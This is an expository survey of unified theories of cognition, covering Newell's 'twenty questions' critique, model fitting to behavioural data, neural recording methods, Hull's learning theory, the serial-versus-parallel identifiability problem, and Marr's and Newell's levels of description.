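# Unified theories of cognition and the gap between computational and biological explanations of intelligence

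## What a theory of cognition explains and what evidence it answers to

A unified theory of cognition is a single set of mechanisms meant to explain perception, memory, learning, reasoning, language and action, the abilities collectively called cognition. Most research on cognition deals with one small piece at a time, such as how people hold a phone number in mind or choose between two gambles. The American computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell (1927–1992) complained in 1973 that the pieces were not adding up to an account of the mind, and in 1990 he published his own theory to show what such an account could look like. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) applied this theory to quick responses to a signal, typing, memory, improvement with practice, arithmetic puzzles, sentence comprehension, and the stages by which children come to understand a balance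 beam.

A unified theory of cognition has to fit both behavioural and neural data. Behavioural data are records of what people do in experiments, such as their choices, errors, response times, eye movements and spoken reports. Neural data are records of brain activity or structure. Neither can count for or against a theory that is too vague to make predictions that the data could contradict, which is why most of the work takes the form of computer programs.

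### Computational models and behavioural data

A computational model of a cognitive ability is a program that does the task itself and so produces predicted choices, errors and response times, though many models predict only one of the three, usually choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) provides a standard teaching example. On each trial, a person picks one of two slot machines, A or B, and it pays either one point or nothing. Machine A pays on 20% of plays and machine B on 80%, but the person is not told this. Each trial leaves a short record, such as "chose B, won, 640 milliseconds", and an experiment might collect a thousand of them.

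One simple model of this task gives each machine a value, its expected payout, which starts at zero. After each play, the model changes the value Q of the chosen machine to Q + α(r − Q), where r is the payout and α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The larger the gap between the actual and expected payout, the more the value changes. If B's value exceeds A's by d, the model chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). When β is zero, the choices are random, and when β is very large, the model almost always chooses the machine with the higher value.

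Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 5. On the first trial both values are zero, so the model gives each machine a probability of 0.5. The person picks B and wins, which raises B's value to 0.1 and the probability of choosing B on the second trial to about 0.62.

### Free parameters and fit

The theory does not require α to be 0.1. Both α and β are free parameters, numbers that the researcher adjusts until the model matches the data as closely as it can. Researchers usually measure the match with the negative log-likelihood, which they calculate by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice the person made, reversing the sign, and adding up the results. A lower score means a closer match.

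In the example, the first choice had a probability of 0.5, which gives the model a penalty of 0.69. If the person picks B again, at a probability of 0.62, the second penalty is 0.47, for a total of 1.17. A model that only flips coins would get a penalty of 0.69 twice, or 1.39, so the learning model does better. If the person had switched to A instead, the learning model's second penalty would have been 0.97, and its total would have been worse than the coin-flipping model's. Raising α to 0.5 makes the second prediction more confident. The model now gives B a probability of 0.92, so the penalty is only 0.08 if the person stays with B but 2.58 if the person switches. Fitting a model means searching for the parameter values that give the lowest total penalty over all the trials.

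A model with enough free parameters can fit almost any data. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a "model" with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person did. Its negative log-likelihood is zero, a perfect score, but it explains nothing and predicts nothing about the next experiment. One remedy is to test the fitted model on data that were not used to fit it. Another is to penalise parameters. The Bayes Information Criterion, where lower scores are better, doubles the negative log-likelihood and adds the logarithm of the number of trials for each parameter. Over a thousand trials, the memorising model scores about 6,908, while a model with no parameters that chooses between two options at random scores about 1,386.

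Such penalties detect only the crude cases. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, object that a good fit is weak evidence until the reader knows which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether they were ever likely. A model can also fit best while failing to reproduce the behaviour that matters. Wilson and Collins describe a simulated learner on a task where the good option and the bad one sometimes trade places. A model that only repeats its recent choices fits the learner's record better than a crude model that stays after a win and shifts after a loss, because the learner does tend to repeat itself. But the repeating model's choices don't depend on reward, so when it is simulated on the task by itself, it never follows the good option to its new place. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*,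 found that models that omit a real component can pass the standard tests of fit and still give biased estimates of the components they include.

### Neural data

Behavioural data leave much about mental processes uncertain, so researchers also measure the brain. The two methods most relevant to what follows have nearly opposite strengths.

In single-cell recording, an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the brain to detect the electrical spikes of neurons right beside its tip. Each spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the timing is close to exact. The method requires surgery, which mostly restricts it to animals, and for decades it yielded only a handful of cells at a time. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, pooled recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice,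 covering 279 brain areas during one simple task. As *Decoding decision-making behavior from sparse neural spiking activity* describes it, an image appears on one side of a screen and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre, earning water if it succeeds and a burst of noise if it does not. Neurons whose activity was related to the coming movement turned up almost everywhere in the brain, which makes it harder to tie one step of the task to one place. The newest probes can record more of this activity at once. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded on 3,072 channels simultaneously in mice.

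Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each holding about a million brain cells according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. Each image typically takes a couple of seconds, so an entire slot-machine decision can happen between one image and the next.

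In *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2012) argues that better scanners would not remove the method's main difficulty. Experiments that combined electrodes with fMRI in monkeys found strong blood responses even where the neurons had stopped spiking. The signal seems to reflect a region's input and internal processing more than its output, and it can fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. So a bright patch on a brain image does not establish that the patch carried out the mental step in question. Logothetis still considers fMRI useful. He thinks that tracking interactions between whole brain systems cell by cell, in a human cortex of some ten billion neurons, would make little sense even if it were possible, and that sub-millimetre images every couple of seconds may suit most questions.

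### Production systems, neural networks and architectures

The slot-machine model is two equations and does not describe a whole mind. Theories meant to explain more of cognition have mostly used one of two kinds of mechanism.

Newell and his long-time collaborator Herbert Simon arrived at the first, the production system, by recording people who talked aloud while solving puzzles. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, recount that the solvers' decisions looked less like a fixed sequence of instructions than like separate bits of knowledge, each coming into play when the state of the puzzle suited it. A production system has the same form. It consists of a working memory, which holds a few current facts, and a set of if-then rules that fire when their conditions match those facts. Three rules are enough to add small numbers by counting:

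- **Start:** if the goal is to add two numbers and there is no running total, make the first number the total and the second number the steps left.
- **Count:** if the steps left are more than zero, add one to the total and take one from the steps left.
- **Answer:** if the steps left are zero, say the total.

Suppose working memory starts with "goal: add 3 and 2". On the first cycle, only the Start rule matches, and it writes "total 3, steps left 2". On the second cycle, Start no longer matches because a total now exists, so Count fires and changes memory to "total 4, steps left 1". Count fires once more, and then Answer produces 5. This sum takes four cycles, and 3 + 4 would take six. If every cycle takes the same time, the model predicts how much slower people should be on the harder sum.

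The order of this program's steps depends on what is in memory, and no line of the program lists it. When several rules match at once, the control structure chooses which one fires. PSG, a rule language that Newell built in the early 1970s, took whichever came first in the list. Small choices like this affect what a program does. A four-rule demonstration that Newell published in 1973 ends up printing "HI" over and over because the last rule to fire leaves the facts that triggered it in memory.

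A neural network, the other kind of machinery, consists of many simple units in layers and has no rules to read. The units are joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by the weights on their connections, adds them up, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training repeatedly presents an input, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The psychologist W. K. Estes explains in *Mathematical Learning Theory* that what the network has learned lies in the pattern of weights across many connections, not in any single unit. The units resemble real neurons only loosely.

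Either kind of machinery can serve as the basis of a cognitive architecture, the fixed structure of memories, basic operations and control that a mind uses for all its tasks. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, took the idea from computing, where the hardware stays the same while the programs change. In the adding example, the three rules are knowledge, which a person could learn or forget, while the working memory and the cycle of matching and firing belong to the architecture. Newell and colleagues argue that if the architecture worked perfectly, one could predict behaviour from a person's goals, knowledge and situation alone. The architecture is therefore hard to observe except through its imperfections, such as how long things take, what slips out of memory and which words get swapped in speech. They also listed ten demands that a human architecture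 has to meet, including operating in real time, using language, learning continuously and having some sense of self. These demands are a reason to be wary of models of single tasks, since a memory mechanism that works well in a memory experiment may be useless to a system that also has to talk.

### The grand theories and what came after

In the 1930s and 1940s, several psychologists had already tried to derive most of behaviour from a few laws of learning, which they worked out largely on animals. The most ambitious was Clark Hull of Yale University. Hull (1935), in *The Conflicting Psychologies of Learning*, deplored the wide disagreement among psychologists. His remedy, set out in full in 1943, was a system of axioms from which anyone could derive testable predictions. Its central quantity was habit strength, H = M(1 − e^(−cN)), which grows quickly over the first few of N learning experiences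 and then levels off towards a maximum M, at a speed set by c. Hull multiplied habit by motivation to get the tendency to act, so his theory predicted that a well-trained rat would not act if it had no hunger. In the 1940s about 40% of the experimental articles in two leading journals referred to Hull's work, according to the psychologist Abram Amsel in *Hull, Clark L. (1884-1952)*.

Accounts of why Hull's theory collapsed differ. Robert Bolles, in *Learning Theory*, names two failures. Hull held that rewards work by reducing a drive such as hunger, but by 1950 experiments with a sweet taste that had no food value had shown that this was wrong. The second failure was worse. To explain why animals head for places where food has been, Hull relied on a tiny internal response that no one could measure. His rival Edward Tolman said that the animal expects food there, but no one could measure expectations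 either, so no experiment could decide between them. Estes blames the theory's structure, saying it had too many assumptions, joined too loosely to test. Suppes (1989), in *Current directions in mathematical learning theory*, is harsher and denies that anyone could derive a nontrivial new quantitative prediction from it. Fashion also played a part. Amsel points out that the psychologists who modeled the mind on computers in the following decades were reacting against this whole style of work.

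Later theorists have most reason to worry about the complaint about too many assumptions, because it is the problem of free parameters on a larger scale. A theory of the whole mind needs many parts, and each part gives the theorist another way to adjust the theory to fit the data. As part of their case against Newell, Cooper and Shallice argued in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) that his approach did not adequately counter the difficulties the grand theories had faced.

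Parts of Hull's system did well once separated from the rest. His growth law implies that habit strength changes on each trial by c(M − H), which is the slot-machine update with different letters. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner replaced H in that formula with the combined strength of all the signals present. The new version explained why an animal that already knows a light predicts a shock may learn nothing about a tone later added to the light. From 1950 on, Estes and others also built small mathematical models, each suited to a few kinds of experiment. In 1992 Newell described a field with a massive number of reliable findings and many "microtheories" about them, but very little to connect one with another.

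### What "unified" can mean

Later attempts to connect them have had different goals. Newell wanted one set of mechanisms, with the same memories and control structure used in both typing and reasoning. *Unified Theories of Cognition: Newell's Vision after 25 Years* quotes his 1990 statement, "It is one mind that minds them all." Other theorists have looked for a single mathematical principle from which perception, learning and action should all follow, whatever mechanisms produce them. One proposed principle is that brains act to reduce the errors in their predictions. The most recent goal is a single trained network that takes a description of almost any experiment and predicts what people will choose. Such a network could succeed without sharing any mechanisms with the people it predicts. A principle could also be true of every brain but too general to predict which slot machine someone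 will pick next.

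## Newell's complaint of 1973 and his three remedies

In May 1972, leading experimental psychologists presented their latest work at a symposium at Carnegie-Mellon University, and Newell's job was to comment on all of it. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) described himself as half content and half distressed. He admired the experiments, and several of the speakers were among his favourite experimenters, but he could not see how their results would ever combine into an account of the mind.

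### The game of twenty questions

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion and the way chess players take in a position. The list took him only a few minutes, even though he left out any phenomenon for which he could not name a follow-up study. Psychologists mostly tried to explain such phenomena by asking which of two opposites was true. Newell listed 24 of these oppositions, including nature versus nurture, one memory versus separate short-term and long-term memories, and serial versus parallel processing.

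He compared this to the game of twenty questions, in which a player identifies what someone is thinking of by asking yes-or-no questions. In principle, settling 24 independent oppositions would pick out one combination from almost 17 million, but Newell thought psychologists never really settled any. The arguments grew muddier until people tired of them or moved on. He guessed that another thirty years would add about a hundred phenomena and forty oppositions, and he doubted that psychology would be a mature science by then.

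An example appeared in the new issue of *Science* while Newell was preparing his comments. In a dichotic listening experiment, a person hears two series at once, such as 4, 7, 2 in the left ear and 9, 1, 5 in the right. People find it easier to report one ear and then the other (4, 7, 2, 9, 1, 5) than to report pair by pair (4, 9, 7, 1, 2, 5). Donald Broadbent had proposed in the 1950s that switching between ears takes time, and researchers had since written hundreds of papers on the effect. The psychologists Wingfield and Byrnes now offered a new explanation, that items fade the longer they stay in memory.

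If the pairs arrive a second apart and the person then reports one digit a second, reporting ear by ear leaves three digits in memory for three seconds and the other three for six. Reporting by pairs leaves the digits there for 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 seconds. The total is 27 seconds either way, so on these timings fading explains the difference only if digits fade quickly at first and more slowly later. Newell did not judge whether Wingfield and Byrnes were right, but he was confident that their article would not end the dispute.

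### Methods and control

Newell's main explanation for the lack of progress was that people can do the same task by different methods. The counting program described earlier adds 2 and 7 by starting at 2 and counting up seven times, which takes nine cycles. A person who starts from the larger number counts up only twice and needs four cycles. If half the people in an experiment use each method, the average is 6.5 cycles, which matches neither method.

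He drew two rules from this. The first was "Know the method your subject is using to perform the experimental task." The second was "Never average over methods."

Newell's classic example of breaking the second rule comes from research on learning. Suppose each person learns a fact all at once, with a 30% chance of getting it on any given trial. The share of people who know the fact is then 30% after one trial, 51% after two, 66% after three and 76% after four. This curve has the same form as Hull's law for the growth of habit strength. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that learning is gradual, and so get one of the 24 oppositions wrong.

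At the symposium, David Klahr presented timings of people reporting how many dots they saw. For small numbers of dots, each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. When Klahr removed the trials in which people moved their eyes and looked at the remaining trials from a single person, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. The first figure had combined at least two methods of doing the task. Newell was grateful for the correction but asked how anyone could know that 25 was the final figure. Klahr also explained one slightly fast response by the method people used, suggesting that they could stop counting early because they knew there were never more than five dots.

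To narrow down the methods a person might be using, a researcher needs to know the person's goals, the task, and the fixed machinery of the mind. Newell complained that psychologists were describing only parts of this machinery. They measured individual memory stores and processing stages, and sometimes connected them in a flow diagram, but they left out the control structure, which determines what happens next. His main example was a model he respected, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1968 theory of memory. It made precise numerical predictions about many tasks, but Atkinson and Shiffrin had to make up a new control process for each one. As long as theorists could do that, someone else could always propose another way of doing the task.

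His other explanation was that psychologists tended to reduce each other's experiments to the side they supported in some opposition, and to forget the details that might have conflicted with other experiments. This made it easy to attack one finding in isolation. Newell wanted anyone who challenged part of a pattern of results to have to deal with a substantial part of the rest. By that standard he called the Wingfield and Byrnes article "theoretically irresponsible", though he apologised for picking on it.

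### Three remedies

Newell did not claim to know exactly what psychologists should do, but he suggested three ways of working, which they could combine.

One of Newell's remedies was for psychologists to build complete processing models, which are programs that do the experimental task. The nearest example at the symposium was William Chase and Herbert Simon's work on how chess masters remember positions, together with a simulation that Simon had built with Kevin Gilmartin. Newell thought even this fell short, because its control structure was not a serious proposal for the human one. The only such proposal he knew of was the production system. Once a theorist commits to a particular production system, finding a person's method is like finding a program in a known programming language. Several programs may do the task, but each leads to definite predictions about time and memory use.

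**One complex task, done in full.** A group of researchers could choose a task such as chess and design all their experiments to fit into a single account of it. Newell admitted that he knew of no complete success, which he blamed on people not having tried. His best partial example was Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis on mental multiplication of problems like 17 × 638. Dansereau's model had at least half a dozen parameters, such as the time it takes to move a number in or out of memory. He measured these one or a few at a time in separate small studies, rather than fitting them to people's total times, and put the results into the model. This left much less room to make a wrong theory of multiplication match the data by adjusting the parameters.

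**One program for many tasks.** Psychologists could keep their many small experiments but build a single system that reads each experiment's instructions and performs the task. Newell also suggested a program that could take a standard intelligence test. He had some reason for optimism because he also worked in artificial intelligence, where he saw new programs do everything their predecessors did and more. Newell spent much of his later career on this remedy, which led to Soar, as Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts.

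Only the third remedy requires a unified theory. A program for mental multiplication can be complete, and its parameters can come from independent measurements, even if it explains nothing about language or vision.

### Simon's reply

Simon said in 1980 that the game could be won, in the closing chapter of a book on speech. Routledge lists the chapter as "How to Win at Twenty Questions with Nature". He drew encouragement from other chapters in the book, including studies of how people time rapid sequences of speech and typing.

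Newell's case is easier to assess with a later example from Simon's *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), which combis three measurements from separate experiments. People can hold words in short-term memory for only about 2,000 milliseconds without rehearsing them. It takes about 300 milliseconds to retrieve a familiar word or phrase from long-term memory, and about 80 milliseconds to pronounce each syllable. If people remember as much as they can rehearse in the time available, the longest list they can repeat back should satisfy 2,000 = 300C + 80S, where C is the number of familiar units and S is the number of syllables. Without adjusting any parameters, this equation gives a limit of about 5.3 one-syllable words but only 3.7 three-syllable words.

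This is good evidence that small experiments can add up if they yield quantities that other researchers can use. Newell's first rule still applies, though, because the equation assumes that people keep words in mind by repeating them. Describing someone who pictures the words instead would take a different equation.

Simon also denied that psychology goes round in circles, with each school destroying the last. He pointed out that his own theory of verbal learning, a program called EPAM, drew support from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century experiments. He disliked tiny theories of single phenomena as much as Newell did, but he preferred "models of middle range", each covering one broad ability, such as EPAM and the General Problem Solver, which he and Newell had built with Cliff Shaw. Soar belonged to a more ambitious class of models that aimed to cover everything.

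The two men remained close. In his memoir *Allen Newell*, Simon (1997) attributed their separate paths to "different bets" about which research would be most productive. Newell had come to believe that psychologists already had enough data to work out much of the mind's architecture, and that new experiments would be useful only if a broad theory guided them. Simon also observed that every supposedly unified theory starts from one core activity, such as problem solving in Soar, and that its builders then extend it to others. On this view, a unified theory is a middle-range theory that has been extended, and the two men disagreed only about how early to start extending it.

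### Sampling the space of experiments

Fifty years after the symposium, a group of social and cognitive scientists concluded in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) that little had changed. Their main example was whether people perform better as a group than the same number of people working separately. Researchers have studied this for a century and still get conflicting results. Almaatouq and colleagues blame the way experimenters choose the details of their studies. One team gives groups of three a puzzle and ten minutes, while another gives groups of eight a negotiation and an hour. When the results differ, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. Pooling the studies afterwards doesn't help much, because the experimenters never designed them to be comparable.

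Their alternative, integrative experiment design, starts with a list of all the features that might matter, such as group size, time limit and type of task. Each possible experiment is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Eight features with two settings each give 256 possible experiments, twenty give over a million, and the group question might need fifty or more features. Researchers therefore run a sample, fit a statistical model to the results, use the model to choose the most informative experiments to run next, and repeat. They judge a theory by how well it predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

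An earlier study by Baribault and colleagues shows why this can be worth the effort. They re-examined a claim that cues people can't consciously see affect how they trade speed against accuracy. According to Almaatouq and colleagues, Baribault's team randomly varied 16 features across nearly 5,000 miniature experiments, and the cues had an effect only when people could see them.

*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) was the first empirical demonstration of the full framework, according to MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where Almaatouq works. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, and so is tempted to let the others pay. In some versions, players can also pay to punish each other. The study varied 14 features of the game across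 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Depending on the features, allowing punishment raised welfare by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%. "Does punishment help?" is therefore the kind of question Newell warned about, because it calls for a yes or no when the answer depends on the game.

The 2024 proposal was published with several dozen commentaries. Many commentators agreed that there was a problem but doubted the proposed solution. David Kellen and colleagues rejected both the problem and the solution. They argued that ordinary piecemeal experiments had worked well in memory research, where researchers gradually learned which details to control. They also found it hard to imagine Newton discovering his laws by running huge experiments on objects of every shape and texture. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that memory research is one of the better cases, but that even there,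 researchers who compiled the standard findings on short-term memory had called it unrealistic, for now, to expect one theory to explain them all.

Other commentators asked where the list of features would come from. Pietro Amerio and colleagues pointed out that researchers may not agree on what they are measuring. Some who study awareness ask people whether they saw something, while others test whether people can identify it, and these measures rest on different ideas of what awareness is. Putting both into one space would not make them comparable. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, in *Representative design*, objected that an alternative to one-at-a-time experiments already existed. In the mid-twentieth century, Egon Brunswik had urged psychologists to sample situations from the environments people live in. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledged Brunswik's influence but noted that few researchers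 had used his method in seventy years.

The sharpest disagreement was over what counts as a theory. Several commentators wanted a theory to identify causes or mechanisms, and Jonathan Baron thought the results of the new approach would be "blindly empirical". In their reply, Almaatouq and colleagues prioritized accurate prediction, even if the most accurate theories turn out to be too complicated to give anyone a feeling of understanding. The same argument has since arisen over Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in experiments.

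### What remains of the complaint

Newell's broadest claim, that experimental results do not accumulate, now looks too strong. Simon's memory equation and the standard tasks of memory research are exceptions, and Almaatouq and colleagues cite auction design as another. These successes seem to depend on shared tasks or on quantities that carry over from one experiment to the next, and much of psychology has neither.

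His point about methods has held up better. Newell was worried about differences between people within one experiment, whereas integrative design deals with differences between experiments. Alsobay and colleagues had about 20 participants per condition on average. Some may have contributed to the pot because they feared punishment, and others because they were copying their neighbours. A welfare figure for the whole condition averages over both kinds of player, and adding more conditions doesn't change that. Analysing individual choices might separate the two, but only if someone first proposes what each kind of player is doing.

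A map of experimental conditions does not supply the control structure. Newell compared the search for it to working out a computer's machine language from the output of running programs, without ever seeing any code. He expected differences in timing and memory load to reveal the answer, as long as psychologists studied a large and varied enough set of tasks.

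## Levels of description and the problem of telling models apart, 1971 to 1988

Newell expected differences in timing to reveal the mind's control structure, but mathematical psychologists had already found a reason for doubt. One of the 24 oppositions on Newell's list was whether a mental process is serial, dealing with items one at a time, or parallel, dealing with several at once. Townsend (1971), in *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes*, asked how well experiments can tell the two apart. A serial model and a parallel model can predict exactly the same response times.

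### Two models of memory search

In 1966 Saul Sternberg published the best-known experiment in this dispute. A person memorises a short list of digits, such as 3, 8, 5, 1, then sees a single digit and presses one of two buttons to show whether it was on the list. Sternberg found that response times rose in a nearly straight line, by about 40 milliseconds for each extra digit on the list. He concluded that people compare the new digit with the memorised digits one at a time.

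Suppose the list has four digits and the new digit is not among them, so the person has to check all four. In the serial model, the time each comparison takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 milliseconds, so a comparison in progress has about a 1 in 40 chance of finishing in the next millisecond, however long it has been running. Four comparisons take 160 milliseconds on average.

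In the parallel model, all four comparisons start together but share a fixed capacity, just enough to give a single comparison a 1-in-40 chance of finishing in any given millisecond. With four running, each has a 1-in-160 chance, so the chance that one of them finishes in the next millisecond is 4 × 1/160, or 1 in 40. The average wait for the first to finish is therefore 40 milliseconds. The other three then share the capacity, so each has a 1-in-120 chance, and the chance that one of them finishes is again 1 in 40. The same holds with two left and with one left, so the average total is 160 milliseconds.

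The total time has the same distribution in both models, not just the same average, because in each it is the sum of four independent exponential times with the same mean. The standard deviation is 80 milliseconds in both, and running more trials would not distinguish them. If the serial model takes the digits in random order, even the times at which particular digits finish have the same distribution in both models.

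Sternberg had ruled out a different parallel model, in which capacity is unlimited and each comparison has a 1-in-40 chance of finishing in each millisecond, however many others are running. The person must wait for the slowest comparison, which takes 40, 60, 73 and 83 milliseconds on average for lists of one to four digits. That curve flattens, but Sternberg's data followed a straight line. Townsend (1990) points out in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that this left a vast class of parallel models with limited capacity. He complained that many psychologists still took a straight line as proof of serial processing, often because they thought the serial explanation was simpler. He doubted that it always was. When practice makes the line flatter, it seems simpler to suppose that a parallel process has gained capacity than that a serial process has become parallel.

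### Better tests

Townsend collected several experiments that could distinguish serial from parallel models better than Sternberg's. One keeps the number of items fixed and makes some of them harder to process. Suppose there are two items, and each takes an average of 40 milliseconds when clear and 80 when blurred. In the serial model, the average total is 80 milliseconds with no blurred items, 120 with one and 160 with two, so each blur adds 40. If the items are processed in parallel without affecting each other, the averages are 60, 93 and 120. The second blur adds less than the first because the person was already waiting for a slow item.

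The shared-capacity model still passes this test. It wastes no capacity when an item finishes, so the total time depends only on the total work, and blurring an item adds the same amount of work whether or not the other item is blurred.

In another test, people see a display in which every item is a target, so they can respond as soon as they have processed any one of them. Under both the serial model and the shared-capacity model, extra targets don't speed up responses, so a gain counts against both. With unlimited parallel processing, the fastest of four comparisons would take 10 milliseconds on average instead of 40. Townsend judged that experiments of this kind mostly favoured parallel processing.

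Experimenters can also interrupt people partway through processing. If processing is serial, at most one item should be half-finished, whereas a parallel process may leave several half-finished. Townsend and a colleague tried to detect this difference by asking for a second response about each item. The data from their pilot experiment were consistent with the most permissive version of the serial hypothesis but were hard to reconcile with stricter versions.

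Townsend expected most answers to be local, with people handling simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially. Newell had asked whether psychology should test oppositions or build broad models, and Townsend thought it needed both. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart", partly because researchers often confuse the serial–parallel question with others, such as how much capacity there is and when processing stops.

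### Pictures and propositions

John Anderson, who later built the cognitive architecture ACT-R, raised a broader version of the problem. Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about whether the mind imagines a scene using something like a picture or a set of propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the knight attacks the king". In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behavioural data could not settle this, because a theorist can make up for a difference in representations with a difference in the processes that use them.

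Anderson's example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. The further the letter is from upright, the longer they take. In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros. The model turns the grid by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In his propositional model, the letter is a list of lines, with their lengths, the angles between them and their angles to the letter's axis. This model changes the numbers for orientation by a small amount at a time. If every step takes the same time, both models take twice as long to straighten a letter tilted by 120 degrees as one tilted by 60.

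Anderson also gave a general proof that a propositional model can imitate a picture model, provided that the translation between pictures and descriptions keeps every distinction the picture model relies on. Let f translate each picture into its description, and let f⁻¹ translate the description back. If the picture model changes pictures by a process T, the propositional model can use f⁻¹ to turn its description into a picture, apply T to the picture, and use f to describe the result. To match response times, the propositional model also has to complete all three steps in the time the picture model takes for T alone. Anderson assumed that it could, since nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He added that a much simpler process usually exists, as it does for the tilted letters.

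In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. He also denied that propositional models deserved equal credit merely because they could account for data that had supported image models. Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of mental pictures, also rejected the indeterminacy. He argued that a process adjusted to imitate pictures in one task must also work in other tasks, and that theorists cannot keep adjusting it without losing generality. For instance, the propositional model needs the orientation to change in small steps, but a program could just as easily set it to zero at once. Anderson answered that a program could also redraw a grid in one go, so the small steps are an extra assumption in both models.

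The assumption about speed is the weaker part of Anderson's case. A theory that fixes the time of each basic operation across all tasks does not allow the translation to be sped up whenever necessary. This is an argument for architectures, and Anderson's own advice also supported them. He recommended building a model that covers a wide range of behaviour without worrying about whether other models could do the same. Such a model can still be wrong, and if it is, all equivalent models are wrong too.

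Anderson also considered whether simplicity or efficiency could settle the question. A single code for all information would be simpler, but several would be more efficient, as he illustrated with the programming language INTERLISP. Its ancestor LISP stored everything as lists, but INTERLISP's designers added arrays and strings because some kinds of information were too slow to handle as lists. Anderson thought such considerations might show how many codes the mind has, but not whether one of them is pictorial.

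### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn called a program and a person weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. The counting program described earlier, a program that counts up from the larger number and a program that looks up sums in a table are all weakly equivalent because they give the same answers, such as 9 for 2 + 7.

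*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that researchers need indirect evidence about what happens between input and output to choose between such programs. Pylyshyn thought the main kind was "relative complexity evidence", or how much harder one problem is than another. The program can be a million times faster than the person, as long as the same problems take longer for both. The program that counts up from the first number takes longer for 2 + 7 than for 7 + 2, while the one that starts from the larger number takes equally long for both. Errors can also help, because someone who loses track while counting is likely to be off by one, but there is no such reason to expect near misses from someone who looks up the answer. Eye movements and thinking aloud can provide hints about the intermediate steps.

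Two systems can follow the same procedure only if they have the same basic operations, so strong equivalence also requires the same architecture. Pylyshyn proposed a test for this, which he called cognitive penetrability. If an operation changes with a person's beliefs or goals, it is not part of the fixed architecture. For example, if people rotate an imagined object more slowly when they believe it is heavy, their speed reflects what they know about heavy objects, and a theorist should not attribute it to the architecture.

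Townsend's two models of memory search predict the same time for every list, so relative complexity is not conclusive evidence for one model over another. It is also unclear how much a model must have in common with a person. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, cite Pylyshyn's own warning that a model with no restrictions could be any program that gives the right outputs, while a model with every possible restriction would be a whole human being. They treat how restricted a model is as a matter of degree, and use this to criticise claims about Centaur.

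### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked what a complete explanation of a visual system would include. In his book *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, he described a cash register at three levels.

- **Computational theory:** what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr explained why addition is the right operation for shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods shouldn't affect the price. Paying for them in two batches should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning something for a refund should cancel its cost. These conditions are the rules of addition.
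- **Representation and algorithm:** how the machine writes numbers and what steps it takes. With ordinary numerals, it can add the digits from right to left and carry. Roman numerals would need a different method.
- **Hardware implementation:** the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as toothed wheels or transistors.

Two weakly equivalent cash registers do the same thing, so they match at the top level. Strong equivalence requires them to match at the middle level too.

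Marr thought that different phenomena called for explanations at different levels. The spot that people see after staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation may be a network of neurons with two stable states, but another part is that two different cubes would produce the same drawing. Someone who studied only the neurons would miss the second part. Marr compared trying to understand perception from neurons alone to trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

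### Newell's knowledge and symbol levels

Newell started from computer engineering, where designers can describe one machine as electronic devices, as circuits or as a running program. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), he added the knowledge level above the program. At this level, a system has only goals and knowledge, and it follows a principle of rationality. If it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Suppose a cashier wants to charge the right amount and knows that bread costs £3 and milk £2. An observer can predict that the cashier will ask for £5 without knowing how the cashier adds.

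The symbol level contains the representations and operations that make this possible. In a computer, the level below consists of circuits that move bits between components. In humans, Newell and colleagues identified this lower level with neural circuits, which they described as highly parallel networks of excitatory and inhibitory connections. The architecture supports the symbol level, and they called this arrangement "the eye of the needle" through which any system must pass to be intelligent.

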